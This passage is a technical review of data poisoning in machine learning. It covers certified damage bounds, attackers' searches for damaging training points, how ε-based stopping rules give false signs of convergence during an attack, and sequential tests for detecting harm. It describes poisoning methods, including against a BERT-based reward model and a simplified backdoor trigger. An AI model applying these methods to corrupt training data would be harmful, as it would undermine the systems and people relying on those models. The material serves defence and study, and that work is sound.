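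For the one-parameter example, the calculation takes a few lines. Let the damage be the squared error θ², let the attacker use any values between −5 and 5, and choose V(θ) = 10θ². If θ is positive, the worst poison is 5, which moves the model to 0.9θ + 0.05. The expression becomes

10(0.9θ + 0.05)² + θ² − 10θ² = −0.9θ² + 0.9θ + 0.025

Its largest value is 0.25, at θ = 0.5. Negative values of θ give the same result with poison of −5. No attacker with these resources can therefore keep the average squared error above 0.25, however they time or vary the poison. An attacker who always sends 5 eventually reaches that level, so the certificate is as tight as possible.

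Bose and colleagues update on single data points, so their version also includes random variation that large batches average out. A good V is harder to find for more complex learners, and they found one only for estimating means and for linear classifiers. In tests on pairs of image classes, with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned, the certified limit was always above the damage done by three kinds of attack, and the worst possible damage lies somewhere between the two.

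They also tested a linear reward model, which scores chatbot responses for qualities such as helpfulness. A pretrained language model, BERT, converted the text into numbers, but the certificate covered only the linear part.

ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a plain-language account of the work, says the work applies far beyond estimating means, to uses such as fraud detection and reward models. The paper supports this for linear versions of such systems, but leaves deep neural networks to future work.

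A certificate also holds only if its assumptions are correct. If the operator assumes that 10 per cent of the data are poisoned and the true figure is 20 per cent, the limit no longer holds, and the attacker in the example could double the shift and quadruple the squared error. The calculation also requires knowing the distribution of the clean data. Bose and colleagues avoid this requirement by choosing the learner's settings on related data sets, hoping that the settings will also work well on the new stream.

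### Finding the worst possible attack

Sosnin and colleagues go further and calculate the exact worst case. They write the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem, which includes yes-or-no choices such as whether to change a particular label. As a solver works on the problem, it tracks the most damaging attack found so far and an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. When the two are equal, the solver has proved that this attack is the worst possible. If it runs out of time first, the upper bound is still a valid certificate that no attack can do more damage than that.

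This precision is currently possible only for very small models. All the experiments used a single linear layer with at most ten input features and between 80 and 320 training examples. On an artificial data set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour which attack was worst only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels.

The method also assumes that the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed and known. An operator with good records could reconstruct both after a round of retraining, but can't know in advance what data will arrive in a live stream.

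### Checking successive tasks

Besides their impossibility result for attacks that shift a fixed share of all tasks, Hu and Duan found two cases in which a learner can still converge to the right model. In the first, the attacker poisons many tasks but adds only limited noise that averages to zero. In the second, the attacker can make changes of any size but poisons only a few tasks, however long the sequence becomes.

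For the second situation, they propose a check between successive tasks. The size of an update doesn't reveal whether the batch was poisoned, because clean data can also cause a large update when they correct earlier damage. In the one-parameter example, the first poisoned batch moves the prediction up by 0.05. If the attack stops after the prediction has reached 0.5, the first clean batch moves it down by the same amount.

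Hu and Duan's score combines the last two updates in a way that removes the influence of everything before them. If Δ(t) is the change in the prediction in round t, their formula for the one-parameter example reduces to

score = |Δ(t) − (1 − η)Δ(t−1)| / η

The score equals the difference between the means of the last two batches. It is 0.5 when the poison first arrives and again when it stops. When the score is much higher than its recent average, the learner discards the last two updates and returns to the model before them, because the score doesn't show which of the two tasks was poisoned.

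The same formula shows why the method doesn't suit sustained attacks. If the learner accepts the first poisoned batch, the second batch has the same mean, so the score returns to zero and stays there until the attack ends. The check would therefore not detect the poisoning at the plateau. Hu and Duan recommend it only for infrequent attacks, partly because a learner that rejected every poisoned task in a sustained attack would have almost nothing left to learn from.

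For infrequent attacks, they prove that the error shrinks towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Their upper bound on the error due to poisoning is proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total, so doubling K quadruples the bound and doubling T halves it. The proof covers linear regression in which all tasks share the same correct model and the attacker changes only labels.

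In experiments with larger models, Hu and Duan divided each of two image data sets into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of them at random. One model was a pretrained vision transformer in which they trained only an added linear layer. The other was a convolutional network trained from scratch. The check detected every attack on both. Hu and Duan describe the transformer's test accuracy during the attacks as "deceptively stable", so an operator who relied on accuracy alone would have had no warning.

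The full check would be impractical for large models because the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with a million parameters, it would have to store about three trillion numbers. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation that would reduce this to a few million.

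## Where the threshold epsilon comes from and what it guarantees

The ε rule is much simpler than a certificate or a check between tasks, because it needs only two successive losses and a threshold. In research on data poisoning, it mostly serves to end an attacker's search for damaging data. When an operator applies the same formula to online retraining, it serves a different purpose, and its reliability depends on how the loss approaches its limit.

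### A rule for ending a search

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that draws the boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as it can. Their attacker adds one mislabelled point to the training data and moves it in small steps of a fixed size. After each step, the attacker retrains the SVM and computes its loss on a validation set. The search ends when

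L(new) − L(old) < ε

The attacker wants this loss to rise, so the rule ends the search once a step increases it by too little. The rule does not depend on how high the loss has risen by then.

Each iteration of this search changes the poison and fits the model fully before measuring the loss, whereas a round of online retraining takes a single step and may use the same poison as before. A flat loss in the search therefore doesn't show whether a deployed model has stopped changing.

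In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) kept the same rule when they extended such attacks to neural networks. Jagielski and colleagues use the absolute change instead, so their search ends when |L(new) − L(old)| < ε. Both papers describe ε only as a small positive constant.

The SecML library's tutorial *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models* sets the threshold to 0.000001 and limits the search to 100 iterations. A comment in the code recommends choosing these settings to suit the problem. The search can reach the iteration limit before it meets the threshold, so reports that a search "converged" should state which of the two ended it. Wang and Chaudhuri use no loss threshold. They limit the number of examples the attacker may alter and the number of iterations, and use the symbol ε₀ for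 the size of the search's initial step.

### What one poisoned image did

Biggio and colleagues tested their search on three pairs of handwritten digits: 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. Each SVM trained on 100 images, and the attacker measured the loss on 500 others. In the runs they present, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5 per cent to 15–20 per cent. Mislabelling an image without the search did much less damage, so most of the effect came from the search.

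That one image was about 1 per cent of the training data, and it would probably have mattered far less among 10,000 others. When the researchers added more poisoned images, the error grew steadily but varied a lot between runs. They attributed the variation to the small training and validation sets.

The validation error was generally higher than the error on the test images, of which there were about 2,000 per digit. A footnote by Muñoz-González and colleagues attributes this to the attacker choosing the poison for its effect on the validation set. The attack therefore looks stronger on that set than it really is, as does a model that an operator picks as the best of 20 on one set. Biggio and colleagues attribute this gap, too, to the smaller size of the validation set, but that explanation is weaker because a small sample on its own should produce errors in both directions.

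An attacker therefore needs separate data to measure how well the poison works. In their experiment with digits, Muñoz-González and colleagues used 1,000 images for the search and 8,000 for testing. Poison that made up less than 6 per cent of the training data almost doubled the test error.

The search also uses the hinge loss rather than the classification error itself. The hinge loss is zero for an example that lies safely on the correct side of the boundary and grows the further the example lies on the wrong side, so it can rise without any more images changing class. In two-dimensional tests, Biggio and colleagues found that the hinge loss approximated the classification error well, but an attacker who needs a particular error rate still has to measure that rate.

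### Local peaks, dead ends and edges

A search that always moves uphill stops at the nearest peak, even if there is a much higher one elsewhere. Small steps hardly change the loss at any peak, so the ε rule stops the search at a low peak just as it would at the highest. A smaller ε only brings the search closer to the peak it has already found. Biggio and colleagues report reasonably good local peaks in their two-dimensional tests, but Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) say in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* that searches of this type often get stuck at bad local optima and fail to find effective poison.

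A search can also stop before reaching any peak. An SVM's boundary depends only on training points that lie on the margin or on the wrong side of it. If the poisoned point moves to where it has no influence on the boundary, further small steps don't change the loss, and the search stops however small ε is. Biggio and colleagues warn that this can happen when the starting point is badly placed.

For an SVM with a straight boundary, the validation loss has no peak because it grows without limit as the poisoned point moves further away, so the researchers had to restrict where the point could go. In two dimensions they confined it to a square from −4 to 4 on each axis. The search ended in a corner, and a larger square would have allowed a more damaging attack.

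Even with a threshold of zero, an algorithm can stop at a local optimum. The TRIM defence from Jagielski and colleagues, which repeatedly refits a regression to the points with the smallest errors, stops only when two successive losses are exactly equal. They prove that this must eventually happen because the data has a finite number of subsets. With 100 clean points and 20 poisoned ones, there are about 3 × 10²² subsets of 100, but in their experiments TRIM needed at most a few dozen iterations. The proof guarantees only a local minimum, so the final subset may still contain harmful poison.

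The attacker's search is also sensitive to how precisely the attacker fits the model at each step. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that if the threshold for ending this inner training is too loose, the attacker may calculate the wrong direction for the next step. Imprecise training also affects the stopping rule. If each measured loss could be wrong by up to 0.001, the difference between two losses could be wrong by up to 0.002, and with an ε smaller than that, the decision to stop would partly reflect unfinished training. Their method instead uses a fixed number of training steps, such as 200 for a neural network and 100 for logistic regression, and accounts for the incomplete training.

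### When the loss falls

The signed rule L(new) − L(old) < ε is also met when the loss falls, because any negative number is smaller than ε. This makes some sense in a search for the highest loss, since a fall suggests the last step went past the peak. But the algorithm from Biggio and colleagues returns the poisoned point's latest position rather than its best, so the final answer can be slightly worse than the one before. One of Wang and Chaudhuri's searches avoids this by keeping the most damaging result found so far.

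The signed rule is unsuitable for monitoring a model. Training normally reduces the loss on the incoming data, so the rule would fire in the first round. It would also fire when a model was recovering from an attack. In the one-parameter example, if the poison stops after the prediction has reached 0.5, the mean squared error on clean data falls from 1.25 to 1.2025 in the next round. The signed rule would treat this large change as convergence.

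The absolute rule doesn't have this problem, but it will never stop the search if the loss keeps rising and falling by more than ε. A search that uses this rule therefore also needs a limit on the number of iterations.

### Testing the goal directly

Suya and colleagues start from a target model that the attacker wants to imitate, and add poisoned points one at a time to bring the trained model closer to it. They list three possible reasons to stop:

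- the attacker has used up a budget of poisoned points
- the poisoned model is within ε of the target
- the poisoned model's accuracy meets the attacker's requirement

An attack that stops because its budget ran out may or may not have worked. If the search stops within ε of the target, it has found a model that resembles the target, but that resemblance is only a way to reach the attacker's goal unless the attacker wanted that exact model. Only the accuracy requirement tests the goal directly.

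Here, ε limits the largest amount, over all possible examples, by which the poisoned model's loss exceeds the target model's, not the change between steps. A small change between steps would not limit this gap. The attacker can calculate the gap because they chose the target and, in this study, know all the training data and how the operator trains the model.

Suya and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with suitable penalties on large parameters, the gap after T poisoned points is at most proportional to (log T)/T. Increasing T from 1,000 to 2,000 lowers this bound by about 45 per cent.

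A poisoned model can meet the threshold without achieving the attack's goal. For SVMs, Suya and colleagues set ε at 0.01 on income records, 0.1 on handwritten digits and 2.0 on pictures of dogs and fish. On the income records, the attack aimed to make the model wrong about everyone in a chosen group, and accuracy on the three groups tested fell to 0.5 per cent or less. On the animal pictures, one target model had an accuracy of 67.2 per cent, but the poisoned model still had 71.7 per cent when it met the threshold. An ε of 2.0 is very loose for the hinge loss, because the target could classify an example correctly with a loss of 0 while the poisoned model got it wrong with a loss of 2, and the two would still count as close.

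Another of their results shows the danger of stopping when a score seems flat. The attack targeted an SVM that distinguished ones from sevens with 98.9 per cent accuracy when trained on clean data. The attacker added 6,192 poisoned points, aiming for an error of about 15 per cent.

| Share of the poisoned points added | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 20% | 97.8% |
| 40% | 98.1% |
| 60% | 97.3% |
| 80% | 92.7% |
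| 100% | 85.9% |

Between the first and third measurements, the attacker added about 2,500 poisoning points and accuracy changed by only half a percentage point. The next 2,500 reduced accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, so someone who looked only at the earlier scores might have wrongly concluded that the attack had stalled. Suya and colleagues calculate that no attack could have produced the final model with fewer than 4,904 poisoning points, about 79 per cent of the number they used.

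### What a small change guarantees

To know how far a loss still has to go, someone needs to know more than the size of its last change. Suppose that there is no random variation and that the loss is approaching a limit. Let g(t) be the remaining gap after round t. If each round multiplies the gap by the same factor ρ, the change in the next round is

g(t) − g(t+1) = (1 − ρ)g(t)

The rule fires when this is less than ε. The gap left after that round is then

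g(t+1) = ρg(t) < ερ/(1 − ρ)

The remaining gap is less than 9ε when ρ = 0.9, but the bound rises to 999ε when ρ = 0.999. In that case, a rule with ε = 0.005 could be satisfied while the loss is still almost 5 units from its limit.

With a perfectly smooth curve, ρ is easy to estimate, because it equals the ratio of two successive changes. If the loss changes by 0.010 and then by 0.009, ρ is 0.9 and the remaining gap is 9 × 0.009 = 0.081. An operator could then stop when this estimate is small enough, instead of relying on the last change alone. (Random variation in the loss makes the ratio much less reliable.)

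This estimate fails if different parts of the model settle at different speeds. Suppose the gap is the sum of a fast part, which starts at 1, and a slow part, which starts at 0.1. Each round, the fast part shrinks by a tenth and the slow part by a thousandth. With ε = 0.005, the rule fires in round 30. By then the fast part has mostly gone, but 97 per cent of the slow part remains. The total gap is 0.14, about 28 times ε, even though most of the recent change came from a part with ρ = 0.9.

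Some losses approach their limit more slowly than any constant factor would imply. If the gap is c/t, the change from one round to the next is about c/t². The rule then fires when t is about √(c/ε), which leaves a gap of

c/t ≈ √(cε)

With c = 1 and ε = 0.005, the gap is about 0.07, or 14 times ε. Reducing ε to 0.000001 still leaves a gap of 0.001, a thousand times ε. To halve the gap, the operator has to divide ε by four.

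A loss can also grow without bound while its changes shrink towards zero. If it grows as log t, each round adds about 1/t, so the rule is eventually satisfied for any positive ε even though the loss never converges.

A simplified backdoor shows both of these slow patterns. Suppose that only the attacker's examples contain the trigger and that a single parameter w, starting at zero, controls how the model responds to it. The model gives the attacker's answer whenever w is positive. Training uses a learning rate of 1 and the logistic loss averaged over only the triggered examples, which is ln(1 + e^(−w)). Once w is large, each round adds about e^(−w) to it, so w grows roughly as ln t, where t is the number of rounds, and the loss on the poisoned examples falls roughly as 1/t.

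The loss on the same triggered inputs with their correct labels is ln(1 + e^w), which is close to w when w is large, so it grows as ln t. With ε = 0.005, the rule fires after about 200 rounds, when this loss is about 5.3, but the loss would keep growing and reach about 13.8 after a million rounds. The attack had already succeeded in the first round, when w became positive and the model started to give the attacker's answer.

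In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove a more general result about logistic regression without a penalty on large parameters. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes perfectly, training gradually turns the model's boundary towards the one with the widest margin, but very slowly, at a rate only logarithmic in the convergence of the loss. They argue that this helps explain why further training can be useful when the training loss is already tiny, and even when the validation loss is rising. Stopping training because the training loss has flattened could therefore leave the boundary well short of where it would eventually settle.

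### False stops in the one-parameter example

A false stop occurs when the ε rule fires while the loss it watches is still far from its limit. In the one-parameter example, this can happen in the first round of an attack. Suppose an operator sets ε to 0.005 and watches the expected mean squared error on clean validation data, θ² + 1. (This is twice the loss in the earlier table, which used half the squared error.) The attack raises it from 1 to 1.25, and the rise after t rounds is

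0.25(1 − 0.9^t)²

After the first round, the loss has risen by 0.0025, which is less than ε, so the rule's condition is met. That rise is just 1 per cent of the eventual total.

The curve starts flat because the model was at the minimum of its validation loss when the attack began, so a false stop is especially likely when the model was well trained. An operator who had applied the rule before the attack would have seen it trigger in every round and would notice nothing new in the first poisoned round.

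If the operator ignores this first signal, the loss changes by 0.0065 in round 2, and the change per round stays above the threshold until round 22, when the rule fires again. By then the loss has covered about 81 per cent of its rise and the prediction is 0.451. The remaining gap in the loss is 0.047, slightly more than 9ε, because the gap doesn't shrink by exactly a tenth each round. It shrinks by only 1 per cent in the first round, and the shrinkage approaches 10 per cent per round later.

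### Units and learning rates

A fixed ε also gives different results for different versions of the same loss. In every row of the next table, ε is 0.005 and the attacker sends the same poison. The last column shows how much of the eventual rise in clean validation loss has occurred when the rule fires, ignoring any early false stop.

| Loss the operator watches | Learning rate | Early false stop | Later stop | Share of the damage done |
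|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on clean data | 0.1 | Round 1 | Round 22 | 81% |
| Half the squared error on clean data | 0.1 | Rounds 1 to 3 | Round 14 | 59% |
| Ten times the mean squared error on clean data | 0.1 | None | Round 45 | 98% |
| Mean squared error on the incoming batch | 0.1 | None | Round 12 | 51% |
| Mean squared error on clean data | 0.5 | None | Round 7 | 98% |
| Mean squared error on clean data | 0.01 | Every round | None | – |

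In the first four rows, the model makes exactly the same sequence of predictions. Halving the loss moves the later stop from round 22 to round 14, although the factor of one half is only a convention that simplifies the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten delays the stop until round 45. An operator who watches the loss on the incoming batch sees 92 per cent of its fall by round 12, when only about half of the damage to clean predictions has happened.

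Units have the same effect. Jagielski and colleagues rescaled their house prices. If the original prices ranged over a million dollars, a change of 0.005 in the rescaled squared error would equal a change of 5 billion squared dollars in the original units. An ε suitable for the rescaled data would be far too strict for the original prices.

The strictness of ε also depends on whether the loss is a sum or an average. Biggio and colleagues sum the hinge loss over all the validation examples, so with 500 examples, a threshold of ε on the total corresponds to ε/500 per example. With 1,000 examples, the same ε would be twice as strict.

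The learning rate has an even larger effect. In the last row of the table, the model eventually suffers the same damage as in the others, but the loss changes by at most about 0.0013 per round. The rule's condition is therefore met in every round of the attack. This happens at any learning rate below about 0.039. An operator who lowers the learning rate to protect a model from poison, without also lowering ε, could therefore prevent this rule from detecting the damage.

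### Relative thresholds and longer runs

Dividing each change by the current loss removes the effect of units, so multiplying the loss by ten makes no difference. The rule then fires when the loss changes by less than, say, 0.5 per cent. But the constant part of the clean validation loss can make the attack's effect look small. In the one-parameter example, the mean squared error starts at 1 and rises by 0.25 per cent in the first round, so the relative rule still fires too early. If the true values had a variance of 100 instead of 1, the loss would never change by more than about 0.013 per cent in a round, and the relative rule would fire in every round.

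Comparing each change with the total change since the attack began avoids this problem. For example, the operator could stop when

|L(t+1) − L(t)| < 0.01 × |L(t+1) − L(0)|

The constant part cancels on both sides, and so do the units. The rule can't fire in the first round of the attack, because the latest change then equals the total change. It fires in round 30, after 92 per cent of the rise. But the operator has to count from the start of the attack, and a defender usually doesn't know when that was.

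This rule still fires too early when the learning rate is low. With η = 0.01, it fires in round 110, after only 45 per cent of the rise. The operator can largely correct this by comparing losses ten rounds apart instead of one, because ten rounds at this rate move the model about as far as one round at 0.1. The rule then fires in round 310, after 91 per cent of the rise.

The operator can also require several small changes in a row before stopping. With the original mean squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, requiring two in a row prevents the false stop in round 1, and the operator stops in round 23. With half the squared error, the early flat stretch lasts three rounds, so the operator needs four small changes in a row and stops in round 17, after 69 per cent of the rise. With a learning rate of 0.01, requiring more small changes in a row doesn't help, because every change is below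 the threshold.

A minimum waiting time can prevent early false stops in that case too, if it is long enough for the learning rate. In the one-parameter example, waiting for 3/η rounds leaves at most about 5 per cent of the prediction's distance to its steady state. That is 30 rounds at a learning rate of 0.1 and 300 at 0.01. If the mix of data stayed the same, the operator would not need to watch the loss. In a larger model, though, some parameters may respond much more slowly at the same learning rate, so the waiting time has to be long enough for the slowest change that matters.

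## Epsilon with noisy losses, and tests that can replace it

The guarantees of the ε rule assume that the loss follows a smooth curve. In practice, an operator measures the loss on a sample, so the result varies from round to round even when the model stays the same. The model also changes randomly, because each training batch is a sample too. Training a large neural network adds more randomness, such as the order of the data. If this noise is much larger than ε, chance largely determines when the rule fires.

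### How often noise sets off the rule

Suppose an operator in the one-parameter example measures the mean squared error each round on 500 fresh, trusted validation points. Before the attack, the squared errors have a variance of 2, so the measured loss has a standard deviation of √(2/500), or about 0.063. The difference between two independent measurements has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.09. With ε = 0.005, the rule fires when this difference is between −0.005 and 0.005, which happens by chance in about 4.5 per cent of rounds.

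The attack hardly changes that figure. In round 7, when the true loss is rising fastest, it rises by 0.013 and the rule fires with a probability of 4.2 per cent. Once the loss has settled, the probability is 3.6 per cent. The rule is slightly less likely to fire after convergence because squared errors vary more when the prediction is wrong.

Without noise, and ignoring the false stop in round 1, the rule would fire in round 22. With noise, an operator who stops the first time it fires has more than a one-in-three chance of stopping by round 10, when less than half of the damage has happened.

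Better measurement would not solve the whole problem, because the true loss itself fluctuates when batches are small. If each training batch contains only 100 values, each with a 10 per cent chance of being poison, the prediction and the true loss both typically move by about 0.018 per round, even in the steady state. An operator who measured the loss perfectly would see it change by less than 0.005 in only about 22 per cent of rounds.

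### Using the same points for both models

Much of the measurement noise cancels if the operator uses the same 500 points every round. If the prediction moves from θ to θ′ and the true values in the set average ȳ, the measured change in the loss is

(θ′ − θ)(θ′ + θ − 2ȳ)

This is zero when the model doesn't change, whatever points are in the set. With large training batches, the rule's later stop comes in round 22 if ȳ is zero, and one round earlier or later if ȳ is one standard deviation (0.045) from zero.

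The smooth curve can look more accurate than it is, though. The error from ȳ is the same in every round, so more rounds don't average it out. The attack raises the true loss by 0.25, but the measured rise is 0.25 − ȳ. The set also becomes less reliable when it is reused for repeated decisions.

A good compromise is to draw 500 fresh points each round and run both the old and the new model on them. The measured rise in round 7 would then be 0.013, with a standard deviation of about 0.002. The operator must keep the previous model and obtain 500 trusted labels per round, but avoids overusing any one set.

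### Windows, repeated changes and a wider threshold

Operators who compare separate samples can try to reduce the noise by averaging. With a window of w rounds, the rule becomes

|mean of the last w losses − mean of the w losses before them| < ε

Averaging over windows of w rounds divides the standard deviation of the noise in the comparison by √w, so windows of ten reduce it from 0.09 to 0.028. The two windows also start ten rounds apart, which gives the true loss more time to change. But averaging delays the result, because both windows must fall after the loss has settled, which takes 20 rounds with windows of ten.

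Another common fix is to require k small changes in a row. This makes stopping by chance much rarer, but it makes correct stops rarer too if ε is small compared with the noise. With ε = 0.005 and k = 2, the rule would take about 650 rounds on average to stop after the loss had settled.

Successive changes are not independent, because they share a measurement. If one measured loss is too high by chance, the change before it looks too large and the change after it too small, which gives the two changes a correlation of −½. Before the attack, two small changes in a row therefore occur in 0.23 per cent of rounds, compared with 0.20 per cent if the changes were independent. The dependence matters more when an operator averages changes. The average of the last ten changes is

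(L(t+10) − L(t))/10

The losses in between cancel out, so the operator in effect uses only two of the eleven measurements, whereas averaging the losses themselves uses all eleven.

The operator can also set ε from the noise. They measure the loss several times without updating the model, calculate the standard deviation s of the differences between measurements, and set ε to, say, 2s. In the example, that gives 0.18 for single rounds and 0.057 for windows of ten. A change above the threshold is unlikely to be noise, but a smaller one may still be real. The true loss never rises by more than about 0.013 in a round, so almost every stage of the attack would look like a plateau under the single-round threshold.

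The next table compares the rules, assuming the operator checks each one every round. "Rising" refers to a comparison of rounds 1 to 10 with rounds 11 to 20 for the window rules, and to round 7 for the others.

| Rule | ε | Chance of firing while the loss is rising | Chance of firing once it has settled | Average wait once it has settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small change | 0.005 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 27 rounds |
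| Two small changes in a row | 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.15% | About 650 rounds |
| One small change, ε set from noise | 0.18 | 94% | 90% | About 1 round |
| Windows of ten | 0.005 | Under 0.1% | 11% | About 30 rounds |
| Windows of ten, ε set from noise | 0.057 | 5% | 90% | About 20 rounds |
| Both models on the same fresh points | 0.005 | Under 0.1% | Almost 100% | 1 round |

Combining windows with a noise-based threshold works fairly well here, but it doesn't prevent an early false stop. If the operator compares the last ten clean rounds with the first ten poisoned ones, the true rise is only about 0.05, and the rule triggers a stop more than half the time. A slower rise, such as the one at a learning rate of 0.01, would also stay below the threshold.

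With separate samples, the operator would need 640,000 fresh points per round for 2s to equal an ε of 0.005. Running both models on the same points would require far fewer.

### Detecting when training has settled

Researchers who study stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains a model on small random samples, have looked for a better sign of convergence than a small change. Chee and Toulis (2017), in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate*, criticize ε rules because these rules ignore sampling variation and suit deterministic procedures. They add that watching for a rise in the validation error has the same problem, because that error is also random.

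With a constant learning rate, SGD first moves quickly towards the best parameters and then fluctuates around them. To detect the transition, Chee and Toulis use a statistic that Georg Pflug proposed in the 1980s. After each step, the method multiplies the matching components of the last two gradients and adds up the products. This number, the inner product, is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposing ones. The method keeps a running sum

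S_n = S_(n−1) + (gradient at step n) · (gradient at step n−1)

and declares convergence when the sum becomes negative, after an initial waiting period. During the fast phase, successive gradients tend to agree. Near the optimum, noise pushes the model away and the next gradient tends to push it back, so the average product is slightly negative.

Chee and Toulis prove that, under certain assumptions, the sum eventually becomes negative, but this does not guarantee that it does so at the right time. In the one-parameter example with batches of 100, the first two gradients are about −0.5 and −0.45, so their product is 0.225. In the steady state, the average product is only about −0.0017, and individual products have a standard deviation of 0.033, about 20 times as large. Even averaged over 400 rounds, the noise would be as large as the signal, yet the prediction settles in about 30 rounds. The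 positive products from the early rounds add up to about 1.2, so the expected sum takes roughly 700 rounds to fall below zero. Larger batches lengthen this delay because they reduce the noise that produces the negative products.

The diagnostic can also signal convergence too early. In *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020) analyse a learner that has settled and then continues with a lower learning rate η. The learner takes about 1/η steps to settle again, but the sign of the average of the products becomes reliable only after more than about 1/η² steps. For quadratic losses with a simple kind of noise, they prove that the chance of a negative average after any shorter wait approaches one half as η shrinks.

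In their experiment, they ran a million steps of linear regression with 20 parameters and cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value whenever the diagnostic fired. Even with a waiting period of 10,000 steps, it fired so often that the learning rate fell almost to zero and the loss hardly improved. Chee and Toulis had reported that a version that halves the learning rate was competitive with leading methods in many settings. The diagnostic can therefore work in practice, but its sign alone is weak evidence.

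The diagnostic can even indicate convergence while training diverges. If the learning rate is so high that each step overshoots, successive gradients point in opposite directions and the sum quickly becomes negative. Chee and Toulis illustrate this with the same update rule as the one-parameter example. They state that it diverges at learning rates above 1, but it diverges only above 2. Between 1 and 2, the prediction overshoots repeatedly but still converges.

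*Understanding and Detecting Convergence for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2020) adapts Pflug's method to training with momentum, in which each step also includes part of the previous one. The last two steps then tend to point in similar directions whether or not the gradients do, and it is unclear which combination of gradient and momentum to use in the inner product.

### Measuring the distance travelled

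Pesme and colleagues propose measuring how far the parameters have moved from a starting point θ(0). The distance grows while the model is still moving towards its limit and levels off when it settles. They compare it at steps that grow by a constant factor q, such as 1.5, and calculate

slope = [log ‖θ(n) − θ(0)‖² − log ‖θ(n/q) − θ(0)‖²] / log q

A slope of 2 means the distance is growing in proportion to the number of steps, and a slope of 0 means it has stopped growing. Their test for convergence is whether the slope has fallen below a threshold, such as 0.6.

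Suppose an operator in the one-parameter example applies this rule in rounds 8, 12, 18 and 27 of the attack, with large batches. The slope falls from 1.14 in round 12 to 0.83 in round 18 and 0.51 in round 27. The rule therefore fires in round 27, when the prediction has covered 94 per cent of its distance to 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.01 and checks ten times as far apart, it fires in round 270, when the prediction has covered 93 per cent. Using a ratio of two distances makes the rule independent of units, and the growing gaps between checks make it much less sensitive to the learning rate than a fixed ε.

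Pesme and colleagues also tested the distance on ResNet18, an image classifier. Its test accuracy seemed to stop improving around epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), but lowering the learning rate then produced a worse final model. The distance kept increasing noticeably until epoch 150. A rule based on it lowered the learning rate at about epoch 140 and produced a model as accurate as one with a hand-tuned schedule. This is direct evidence that a model can keep moving while its accuracy is flat, though it comes from one network and one data set. The researchers used a standard plateau detector with a patience of 1,000, meaning that it triggers only after 1,000 checks without enough improvement. They did not establish whether that setting would suit other models.

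To choose a useful starting point, an operator under attack has to know roughly when the attack began. The gaps between checks also keep growing, so if one check comes 1,000 rounds after the starting point, the next comes 1,500 rounds after it. Like Pflug's statistic, the distance can show only that the model has settled on the incoming data, not whether those data contain poison.

### Testing for harm instead of convergence

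A defender usually cares more about whether the model has become unacceptably worse than about whether its loss has stopped changing. The defender can check this directly by testing the model's risk, which is its expected loss on the data it receives.

A conventional test isn't suitable for continuous monitoring. If an operator runs a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate on 20 independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that such a test will eventually raise a false alarm on a stable model if the monitoring has no end date. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports false alarm rates for systems that use a language model to judge another model's answers. A conventional test on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75 per cent of unchanged streams from one data set and 67 per cent from another, while a test designed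 for continuous use did so on 3 per cent or fewer.

The standard method for monitoring risk comes from Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. The operator chooses a tolerance m, the largest rise in risk that is acceptable. The hypothesis under test is

average risk up to time t ≤ R₀ + m, for every t

where R₀ is the model's risk on the original data. From a held-out sample of those data, the operator calculates an upper bound on R₀. As new labelled data arrive, the operator keeps updating a lower bound on the average risk so far, and raises an alarm when

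lower bound on the average risk > upper bound on R₀ + m

If the hypothesis is true, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator sets in advance. This holds however often the operator checks and whenever they stop. Researchers often write the tolerance as epsilon too, but this epsilon limits the total harm, not the change from one round to the next.

The operator could instead correct a conventional test for repeated use by making each check stricter than the last. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider a correction that gives check i a share 6/(π²i²) of the total false alarm rate. With a total of 10 per cent, the tenth check gets 0.06 per cent. The correction does not account for successive checks sharing most of their data, so it detects real harm later than necessary.

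### How the guarantee works

Tests of this kind often work like a series of bets against the hypothesis. Suppose a classifier has a known error rate of 10 per cent on clean data and the operator tolerates a rise of 5 percentage points. The operator starts with 1 unit of imaginary money. After each newly labelled example, they multiply their current total by 1.667 if the classifier was wrong and by 0.882 if it was right.

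At an error rate of exactly 15 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.667 + 0.85 × 0.882 = 1, so the bet is fair. At lower rates, the operator loses money on average. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) states the result that turns this into a test, Ville's inequality:

P(money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

If the error rate never exceeds 15 per cent, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 5 per cent. If poisoning raises the error rate to 25 per cent, the money grows by about 3.4 per cent per example and reaches 20 after about 90 examples on average.

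Detection takes much longer when the damage is only slightly above the tolerance. At an error rate of 17 per cent, these multipliers would lose money, and even the best ones for that rate would take about 2,000 examples. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of a related method also falls as the rise in risk grows. An attacker who keeps the damage below the tolerance may never trigger an alarm, so the operator has to set the tolerance at a level of damage they could accept.

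*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* points out that if the schedule of checks is fixed in advance, a test designed for that schedule can be more powerful than one that allows checks at any time.

### What the test needs

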